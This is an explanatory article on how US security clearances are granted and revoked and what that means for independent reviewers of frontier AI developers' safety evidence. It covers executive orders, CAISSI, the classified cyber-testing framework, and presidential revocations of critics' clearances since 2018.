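# Security Clearance Revocation and the Independence of AI Safety Reviewers

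## What is a security clearance, and who can take it away?

A US security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information, which the government has formally restricted because its disclosure could harm national security, up to a stated level. Executive branch agencies issue clearances, and they or the president can revoke them. Some evidence about the safety of the most capable AI models is classified, so an outside reviewer, meaning a person or body that works for neither the government nor the company that built the model, cannot read it without a clearance. President Donald Trump revoked critics' clearances, or announced that he was revoking them, in 2018 and on a larger scale from 2025, and courts disagree about whether they may intervene. No outside AI safety reviewer is publicly known to have lost a clearance over a judgment about a developer,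 so conclusions about such reviewers have to rest on the rules and on what happened to other people.

### From sponsor to access

Scientists cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A sponsor, either a government agency or an employer that already works with classified material, has to request one and give a reason. Suppose CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models, wants a university microbiologist to judge whether a developer's model could help someone make a pathogen, and some of the test results are classified. As printed in the Federal Register, the main presidential order on clearances, *Executive Order 12968* (1995), allows an agency to request a clearance only for a demonstrated, foreseeable need. For one-time work on a classified project, like the microbiologist's, the agency may grant eligibility that expires on a fixed date or event,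 with access limited to that project.

She then fills in a long questionnaire and consents to searches of her financial, credit and foreign travel records until three years after her access ends. Investigators look at her jobs, debts, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal conduct, and may interview colleagues, neighbours and relatives. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article by a former US intelligence official, the Government Accountability Office found that the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. In exceptional circumstances, an agency can let someone start work on temporary eligibility during the investigation.

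The field draws researchers from many countries, but the order reserves ordinary eligibility for US citizens. A foreign national with special expertise can get limited access for a specific programme only if investigators can properly check the past ten years of their life. That access covers only information that the United States could release to their home country.

Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the file supports a clearance. They weigh what the rules call the whole person: how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

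A favourable decision makes the microbiologist eligible for access to classified information, but she cannot read any until she signs a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. Her duty of secrecy under the agreement continues after her access ends. She has a need to know when someone who lawfully holds a particular document determines that she requires it for an authorised government task. An eligible person may therefore still be refused a particular document.

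The clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and eligibility for one covers those below it. Top Secret marks information whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, as Katsas (2024) explains in *Lee v. Garland*, a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Some material carries further restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes protect particular projects, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may still be denied access to them. A clearance is also not permanent. Under a change that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2026), announced in May, contractor staff must file an updated questionnaire every five years instead of undergoing a periodic reinvestigation.

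### Where the power comes from

The clearance system rests mostly on the president's own authority. Article II of the Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch and commander in chief. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court read it as also giving him power to control access to national security information and to decide who is trustworthy enough to see it. Katsas recounts that presidents have required clearances by executive order since at least the early 1950s. Congress also played a part in 1994, when it directed the president to establish access procedures by order or regulation (US Code, GovInfo).

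Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, leaves individual clearance decisions to agency heads. Under the order, the review procedures create no "procedural or substantive rights". An official who ignores them violates a presidential instruction, but the order gives the person affected no right to enforce them, and courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions. A president can also amend or bypass the order. In January 2025 Trump authorised incoming White House staff to receive interim clearances at the highest levels for up to six months, and Homeland Security News Wire relays a report that one close aide, Natalie Harp, worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process.

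### The grounds, and whether criticism is one of them

Adjudicators across the government apply a single set of criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in 2016. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints the directive. Its thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. One act can fall under several guidelines. Marijuana use, for example, can fall under three, according to Federal News Network's *What the executive order on marijuana reclassification means for security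 clearance holders* (2026).

Criticism of officials or companies is not on the list. Guideline A, on allegiance, comes nearest, but it covers sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism, sedition and the use of force or illegal means to influence a government. Henderson (2019) reads it as a rule about unlawful speech or action. Guideline A seldom comes up. On the trade site ClearanceJobs, a lawyer whose office represents hundreds of clearance holders and applicants a year reported having seen it used only once.

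Guideline E, on personal conduct, is broader. It covers "questionable judgment", disruptive behaviour, breaches of a written commitment to an employer, and the release of proprietary information (a company's own confidential material). It would plainly cover a microbiologist who published a developer's confidential test results but not, on any ordinary reading, one who published only her opinion that the tests were inadequate. However, the guideline also admits adverse information that no other guideline covers if it supports an overall assessment of untrustworthiness. Executive Order 12968 bars discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but does not list political opinion.

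*Lee v. Garland* shows how an employee's criticism of an agency can enter a clearance review without being a ground for revocation. Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer, failed polygraph examinations in 2013 and 2014, and the bureau revoked his clearance. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third examination in 2018. Before it began, Lee admitted that he had been a source for press articles about FBI polygraph practices he considered improper, but during the examination he refused to say more about what he had told reporters. The committee upheld the revocation, citing his refusal and signs of deception. Guideline E lists refusing to answer investigators as a concern, but not speaking to the press about bad practice. Lee alleged that the FBI had punished him for protected speech. The judges held that they could not consider the claim, so nobody outside the committee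 can tell how much the articles influenced its decision.

### How an agency revokes a clearance

For a person whom an agency finds no longer to meet the standards, Executive Order 12968 prescribes the following course:

1. The agency gives a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits.
2. On request, it supplies within 30 days the documents behind the decision, so far as the freedom of information and privacy laws would release them. The person may also ask for the whole investigative file.
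3. The person may hire a lawyer or other representative, at his or her own expense.
4. The person replies in writing and may ask for a review.
5. The agency reports the result in writing, with reasons, the name of the deciding authority and notice of the right to appeal.
6. The person appeals in writing to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head appoints the panel and may take the final decision personally after hearing its recommendation.

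At some point in the process, the person must also get a chance to appear and present evidence before an authority other than the body that investigated them.

Federal employees receive this procedure, with variations between agencies. At the Pentagon, an administrative judge of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the employee and writes a recommendation, and an appeals board in the employee's own branch of the department decides, as DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program* explains. DCSA, the agency that runs background investigations, took over a substantial share of these hearings on 8 December 2024, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD makes significant changes to security clearance due process procedures* (2025). ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon legal opinion ends DCSA security clearance hearing program* (2026) reports that a Pentagon legal memorandum recently returned all of them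 to DOHA, and presents this as a defence of independent hearings.

Employees of contractors have stronger protection under an older order, *Executive Order 10865* (1960). It entitles them to a statement of reasons, a sworn reply, a hearing with counsel, and a final notice with a finding on each allegation. They can also cross-examine people who gave evidence against them, which Executive Order 12968 does not guarantee to anyone. The government may withhold some witnesses, such as confidential informants, but then only the department head can rule against the employee, after personally reviewing the case. The DOHA Appeal Board handles these cases for defence contractors and, by DOHA's count, for contractors of more than 30 other departments and agencies.

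The hearing process can be slow. In *DOHA Hearings*, Jones describes a software engineer at a defence contractor who received her statement of reasons in May 2025 and her denial 266 days later. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. Jones cautions that one case does not predict how long others will take.

An unpaid consultant's rights are closer to a federal employee's than to a contractor's. Executive Order 12968 counts "an expert or consultant to an agency" as an employee and makes no distinction by pay, so the microbiologist would get the written procedure and a personal appearance if CAISSI took her on directly. If she did the same work on a contractor's staff, Executive Order 10865 would let her cross-examine her accusers.

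Agency heads can skip much of this procedure. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency omits any step that its head or principal deputy certifies would damage national security by revealing classified information. An agency head may also bypass the whole procedure and end access under another law or order, after determining that the procedure cannot be followed consistently with national security. Executive Order 10865 gives department heads a similar power over contractor cases and forbids them to delegate it. Both orders make the determination conclusive. Neither describes a revocation that the president orders personally.

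### Four ways to lose access

Revocation is the only one of the four that comes with an appeal under Executive Order 12968.

| How access ends | What happens | Appeal under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The agency finds that the person no longer meets the standards | Yes, unless the agency head invokes a security exception |
| Suspension | The agency withdraws the clearance while it reviews new information | None until the agency decides to revoke |
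| Loss of the sponsor | The job, contract or consultancy ends, and the need for access ends with it | None |
| End of the need to know | An official decides that the person no longer requires particular information | None |

The order provides no review of a suspension and sets no time limit on one, although Congress has given whistleblowers some protection by statute. Under the order, a finding that a person no longer needs access is discretionary and "shall be conclusive". An agency that disliked the microbiologist's report could let her consultancy expire without having to explain why.

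These quieter endings do less damage to the person. A revocation goes into databases that agencies share, so other agencies that consider her later can see it. Someone whose need for access ended has no revocation on her record. If she needs access again, the order directs agencies to restore her eligibility without a new investigation, provided that the last one is under five years old, she still has the same employer and nothing relevant has changed.

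Special access programmes have their own rules, which can offer fewer protections. In January 2026 the Air Force abolished hearings for people who lose access to its programmes, including contractors. Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* (2026) reports that the programme office's deputy director now decides from written records, and the only appeal is to the director of the same office. Dan Meyer, a clearance lawyer, told the outlet that the Air Force memo left unclear whether people could see the adverse information or respond to it in writing.

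A small group of officials needs no clearance. Executive Order 12968 excludes the president and vice president from its definition of an employee, and the adjudicative guidelines exclude members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the president. These officials can see classified material because of their office, for purposes such as committee work or deciding a case. The exemption does not cover congressional or court staff, who go through investigation and adjudication like anyone else, or an outside expert whom a committee might call to interpret what its members have read.

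## When does reviewing an AI developer's safety evidence require a clearance?

Most reviews of an AI developer's safety evidence don't require a clearance. The evidence belongs to the company, which can show it to anyone who signs a nondisclosure agreement. A reviewer needs a clearance when the evidence includes information the government has classified, or nuclear weapons data that is secret under an act of Congress. This restricted material is usually the government's own tests of whether a model could help hackers or weapon makers, and intelligence about people trying to use models for those purposes.

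### Company secrets, classified information and nuclear data

An outside reviewer mostly reads proprietary material, such as internal safety procedures, logs of AI agents' actions, incident records, and results of tests the company ran or paid for. Contract and trade secret law protect this material, and the company decides who sees it. A reviewer who leaks it may face a lawsuit and will probably not get another contract, but she has not broken any classification rules.

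President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. If a developer tests whether its model can break into a computer network, the result is normally proprietary rather than classified, however alarming it is. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, can classify the result of a similar test it runs using techniques it has seen foreign hackers use, and the developer's own staff may then need clearances to read it. The same goes for a biological test that draws on what government scientists know about weapons.

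Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify it first. Read literally, the rule covers a weapon design that a private scientist works out at home, or one that an AI model generates on a company's servers. Courts have never settled how far the government can enforce it against people who had no access to government secrets. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author had never held a clearance. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, before an appeals court could rule.

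The Energy Department issues its own clearances for this data, called Q and L. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested AI models for nuclear misuse. By Anthropic's account, the company began working with the NNSA in April 2024 and put a version of its model Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where government specialists could question it without exposing weapons data. The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, in a form its technical and policy staff could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations, and reported in August 2025 that it was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing.

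A reviewer without a clearance could repeat that measurement if Anthropic let her, but she would struggle to judge whether the list contains the right warning signs. That requires knowing which steps in building a weapon are hard, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. Developers can avoid this problem by employing people with clearances. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that its own cleared researchers would advise the US national laboratories on nuclear security work.

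### Reviewers whom the developer hires

Outside evaluators mostly work under contract or by agreement with the developer, which chooses them, sets the terms and can end their access. They need no clearance for the company's own material, but they have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

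METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, with access much like that of its employees. NPR points out that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Embedded evaluators still need a clearance to read classified information, as employees do.

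On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but without these definitions a developer could hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review. *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, an article in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, reports that the administration has not explained how it will supervise compliance. Neither NPR nor Desai mentions any requirement that the auditor hold a clearance.

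California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to hire third parties, and they may redact trade secrets and material that could harm national security. NPR reported soon after the accord that no law required outside evaluation, but Illinois's SB 315, which provides for outside audits of large developers, is at least a partial exception.

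A state cannot issue a federal clearance or order a federal agency to hand over classified files, so auditors working under state law rely on the developer's own records. If those records refer to a classified government test, an auditor cannot check the company's account of it unless a federal agency has cleared her and agrees that she needs to see the result.

### Testing at CAISSI

CAISSI, which would have sponsored the microbiologist's clearance, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISSI's parent institute access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing the results. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the government announced similar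 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, based on ones the Biden administration had reached.

Much of the centre's work needs no clearance. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the centre in June 2025, he told it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Its staff need clearances when they use classified material, for example in joint work with the NSA or the Energy Department.

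The centre published some of its findings until June 2026. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told it to stop while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally but had still not resumed publishing in November, so outsiders have no public account of its recent results, including those that don't need to be kept secret for national security.

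Over the same months the White House took more control of the centre. In April it asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the report, they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

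In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that findings might be altered or toned down to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

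The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, and its statement instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The closest thing to an official explanation came in October, when a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

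The arrangement may already have changed. On 19 November, administration officials said that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Trump has also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal AI policy. Clayton's office also sets the government-wide criteria for clearances, so he now has a leading role in both.

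### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, interrupted CAISSI's publications. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

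The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

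The tests are therefore classified under the order. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define which researchers qualify. A researcher who wanted to check whether the threshold made sense would need a clearance and an official willing to show it to her. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so it gives the microbiologist no access and does not provide for testing whether a model deceives its users.

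It was less clear at first whether the framework itself was classified, and Axios noted that the order did not designate it as such. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the previews. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

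By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed the suit on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The White House seemed to accept that some of the material was unclassified. A spokesperson said that being unclassified did not mean officials would broadcast it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The first documents the government released came to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out.

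On 30 October the government took a firmer position, withholding all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. They included a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, lists the grounds given in the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

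The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the act, which covers only information properly classified under an executive order. It is therefore claiming that at least part of the framework is classified. Its letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, but Secret is defined by "serious damage" and Top Secret by "exceptionally grave damage", so the wording does not reveal a level. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

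The government also cited grounds other than classification. For the framework, these were a cybersecurity information-sharing law and the privacy of official deliberations. It withheld 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners partly on national security grounds and partly as confidential commercial information, because it had taken the names from customer lists that companies submitted. A company's secrets can therefore become classified once the government holds them. The messages also identify partners "cleared" for early access to a model, but this appears to mean permission to use the model, not a personal security clearance.

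Because the criteria are secret, outsiders have little chance of finding mistakes in how the NSA applies them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. It proposes having the assessments checked by research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres would not depend on the developers for money, but their staff would still need clearances to see the classified benchmarks.

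### The routes compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the government has not published the answer.

| Route | Who picks the reviewer | Secrecy rule | Clearance needed? | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator under contract, including embedded staff | The developer | Contract and trade secret law | No, for company material | The developer |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer, as far as is known; the accord does not define who qualifies | Contract, as far as is known | None reported | The developer, as far as is known |
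| Auditor under Illinois or California law | The developer | Contract and trade secret law | No, for company material | The developer, though it cannot drop an audit that the law requires |
| Testing at CAISSI | CAISSI and the Commerce Department; the extent of White House control is undisclosed | Agreements with developers, and classification for some material | Only for classified material | The Commerce Department, or the developer by leaving the agreement; the White House's role is undisclosed |
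| NSA assessment under Executive Order 14409 | The NSA; any use of outsiders is undisclosed | Classification | Yes | The NSA, the agency that granted the clearance, or the president |
| Early access under the voluntary framework | The developer and the government together choose trusted partners; the criteria are undisclosed | Nondisclosure terms; details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
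| Nuclear testing with the NNSA | The NNSA | Atomic Energy Act, and classification | Yes, for weapons data | The Energy Department or the president |

A model can go through several of these routes at once. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to SecureBio before release and, according to CBS News, says it also submitted the model to the government under the voluntary framework. SecureBio published how long it had and where it cut its assessment short, so readers can decide how much weight to give its findings. Participants in the government's framework do not have to publish results or even say they took part. A reviewer who lacks a clearance cannot check whatever the NSA decided about Astra without the threshold or the test results, but she can still judge the evidence that OpenAI and its contractors choose to share.

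## Whose clearances have presidents revoked since 2018, and on what grounds?

Since 2018, President Trump or officials acting for him have announced that they were revoking the clearances of about a hundred named people. Most were former intelligence officials, lawyers and political opponents, and at least one was an AI expert inside the government.

### John Brennan, 2018

On 15 August 2018, White House press secretary Sarah Sanders read a statement from Trump revoking John Brennan's clearance. Brennan had directed the CIA under Obama and become one of Trump's harshest critics on television and social media.

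Trump accused Brennan of misleading Congress. In 2014 Brennan had denied that CIA officers searched computers used by Senate staff, and the agency's inspector general later found that they had. An adjudicator could consider that accusation under Guideline E, which covers personal conduct. But Trump also cited Brennan's "wild outbursts on the internet and television" about the administration, and no guideline treats hostile commentary as a security risk.

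Sanders denied that the president was punishing his critics and said he had a constitutional responsibility to protect classified information. Former officials keep their access mainly so that their successors can consult them, and the White House argued that this reason no longer applied to Brennan. Trump gave a different explanation to The Wall Street Journal the same day. He called the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election a sham and said that "these people led it".

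The White House named nine others whose clearances were under review: James Clapper, James Comey, Michael Hayden, Sally Yates, Susan Rice, Andrew McCabe, Peter Strzok, Lisa Page and Bruce Ohr. Only Ohr still worked for the government. Associates of Comey and McCabe said the FBI had already deactivated the two men's clearances. The White House announced no revocation for any of the nine during Trump's first term.

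The White House may never have completed Brennan's revocation either. In May 2019 The New York Times reported, citing a person familiar with the process, that the White House had not done the paperwork needed to revoke his clearance. The announcement still seems to have had an effect. Brennan wrote in his 2020 memoir, *Undaunted*, that the CIA refused to let him consult his official records because of a presidential directive against sharing classified information with him. If both accounts are right, he kept his clearance but lost access to classified information.

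### The laptop letter, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order revoking the clearances of former intelligence officials over a letter that 51 of them had published in October 2020. The letter was about emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The signers wrote that the story had the marks of a Russian information operation, but that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and federal prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

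In the order, *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (White House, 2025), Trump stated that the signatories had coordinated with the Biden campaign and "falsely suggested" that the story was Russian disinformation. Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, gave some support to the claim about the campaign when he told House investigators that a call from Antony Blinken, then a campaign adviser, had prompted the letter. The order instructed the Director of National Intelligence to revoke any active clearances the signatories held, with no hearing beforehand.

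Supporters argued that the signatories had misused their standing as intelligence professionals. Fleitz (2025), a former CIA analyst writing for a think tank allied with Trump, called the letter fraudulent and strongly backed the order in *Next Steps for President Donald Trump's Executive Order*. He does not speak for the administration, but the White House also presented the revocations favorably. It listed them among Trump's actions for free speech and against censorship in *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025), which accompanied an order against Krebs, a former head of federal cybersecurity.

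The order affected some signatories more than others. Many had retired, and it had no effect on those without an active clearance. Others still worked with the government. House Republicans found that Morell and a former CIA inspector general were under contract to the agency when they signed the letter.

The same order covered John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, on a different ground. Trump accused him of filling a memoir with sensitive information. According to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, Bolton replied that the government had cleared the book after an intense review, and the Biden Justice Department had ended a criminal investigation into the matter. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bolton for keeping and sharing national defence information, based on diary-like notes he had sent to relatives, and he pleaded not guilty. Bolton is a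 prominent critic of Trump, but an adjudicator could also have had real questions about him.

Later that January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew the clearance of Mark Milley, the retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and publicly criticised Trump. Joe Kasper, the Defense Department's chief of staff, said that undermining the chain of command was corrosive to national security.

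### The March 2025 memorandum

On 21 March 2025 Trump signed a memorandum revoking access to classified information for 15 named people "and any other member" of Joe Biden's family. The White House's *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information* (2025) gives the same single reason for all of them, that their access was "no longer in the national interest". It makes no accusations and, unlike the January order, does not describe what they had done.

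Most of the names have an obvious connection to Trump:

- Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton had run against him.
- Letitia James, New York's attorney general, had won a civil fraud case against him, and Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, had secured his criminal conviction.
- Andrew Weissmann had worked on the special counsel's Russia investigation.
- Fiona Hill and Alexander Vindman had testified in his first impeachment, and Norman Eisen had advised the House Democrats who conducted it.
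- Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger were the two Republicans on the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021.
- Mark Zaid, a lawyer who specialises in clearance cases, had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to that impeachment.

Blinken, Jake Sullivan and Lisa Monaco, the remaining three, had held senior posts under Biden.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that critics saw the memorandum as retaliation for Biden's decision in 2021 to stop Trump's intelligence briefings. Biden had cited Trump's erratic behaviour. Trump made the link himself on 7 February, when he first announced that he was ending Biden's access and wrote that Biden "set this precedent in 2021" (quoted on the website of the radio host Joe Pags). But former presidents receive briefings as a courtesy and don't need a clearance for them, so the precedent applies to Biden and does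 little to justify revoking a practising lawyer's clearance.

The revocation made a practical difference to only some of the 15. Zaid used his clearance to represent clients in classified matters. He called the revocation retribution for representing people adverse to the government, sued, and regained his access in January 2026. The effect was probably small for politicians who had left office and for state prosecutors whose work did not involve federal secrets. Under the memorandum, if one of the 15 had a clearance through a company, the agency that granted it had to tell the company that the person could no longer see classified information. The same would apply to a scientist on a contractor's staff if a similar memorandum named them.

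Before the decision took effect, none of them received the written explanation and opportunity to reply that Executive Order 12968 prescribes. Trump used the same method in orders against several law firms that spring.

### The 37 officials, August 2025

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, posted a list of 37 current and former officials on X and announced that she was revoking their clearances at Trump's direction. She accused them of politicising and manipulating intelligence and of leaking classified material. Leaking is a recognised ground for revocation, but she accused the group as a whole and published no evidence tying any individual to a specific act.

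The list mixed well-known former officials with people unknown to the public. According to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026), some had worked on matters that had long angered Trump, such as the intelligence agencies' finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help him. According to press reports at the time, several had signed a 2019 letter supporting the impeachment inquiry. The Wall Street Journal reported that the list also named an undercover CIA officer, and that Gabbard's office had not properly consulted the CIA first.

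One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, an NSA expert on AI and advanced mathematics who, unlike most of the former officials, still needed his clearance every day. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the agency's acting director, appealed to Gabbard on his behalf and she refused, according to a New York Times report relayed in WMAL's *nsa boss tried to save scientist from clearance purge* (2025). Of all the revocations, Nguyen's comes closest to AI review, but he was a government employee, not an outside reviewer, and there is no public sign that his work on AI had anything to do with the decision. His case also shows that a sponsor's support may not protect a reviewer once the decision has moved above the sponsoring agency.

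### Frank Kendall, August 2026

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under Biden, accused Trump in The New York Times in July 2025 of governing through fear. A year later he told the newspaper that there had not been time to make all the normal modifications to the Boeing 747 that Qatar had given Trump for use as Air Force One, and that he was surprised to see it flying outside the United States, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revokes security clearance from Biden's Air Force secretary* (2026). In early August he also expressed doubts to The Wall Street Journal about plans to add more security features.

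Less than a week later, on 7 August 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced on social media that Kendall had lost his access to classified information and could no longer hold any "sensitive" position. Parnell alleged that Kendall had disclosed classified information about the aircraft's capabilities to a news outlet, and defended the decision by calling the protection of such information "a non-negotiable duty". Kendall denies disclosing any classified information.

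Unlike the March 2025 memorandum, this was an allegation of specific misconduct that, if true, would justify revocation under the ordinary guidelines. Parnell did not identify the information or the outlet. Zaid, who now represents Kendall, said that the social media post was the department's only contact with his client. In *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (Military Times, 2026), he said that the Pentagon would usually give a contractor a statement of reasons and a chance to respond. An agency head can skip those steps to protect national security, but the public cannot tell whether Hegseth used that exception or simply ignored the steps.

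The remarks attributed to Kendall are about schedules and his own surprise, and don't look like technical secrets. That is weak evidence in his favour, because he could have told the reporters more than they printed, and a fact that seems harmless can still be classified. The timing also seems to favour him. The Associated Press reported that Trump had tried to suppress reports of problems with the jet, and that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Times reporters over their coverage in July before withdrawing the subpoenas under criticism from a judge.

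Senior officials usually keep their clearances so that they can advise their successors or work as contractors. Kendall's two known positions are outside government, on the board of the Air & Space Forces Association and as a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It is unclear how often he used his access. He said in August that he would sue, and Zaid was planning a larger lawsuit with others who had lost clearances since January 2025.

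### Kurt Olsen and Jensen Huang

Political loyalty does not fully explain who has lost a clearance, because ordinary vetting can still go against a president's ally. Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who helped Trump contest the 2020 election and later joined his administration, lost a Justice Department clearance after failing a polygraph examination.

However, Olsen's position differs from Brennan's or Kendall's. A department's decision does not bind the president, who can grant access himself, as he did for incoming White House staff in January 2025. An ally who fails a department's vetting can therefore appeal to the president, while a critic whom the president has named has no higher official to appeal to.

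The case of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is harder to interpret. Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026. That autumn he came under scrutiny over his relationship with a businesswoman alleged to have ties to Chinese intelligence, the kind of concern that the guideline on foreign influence covers. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy and never shared sensitive information with her.

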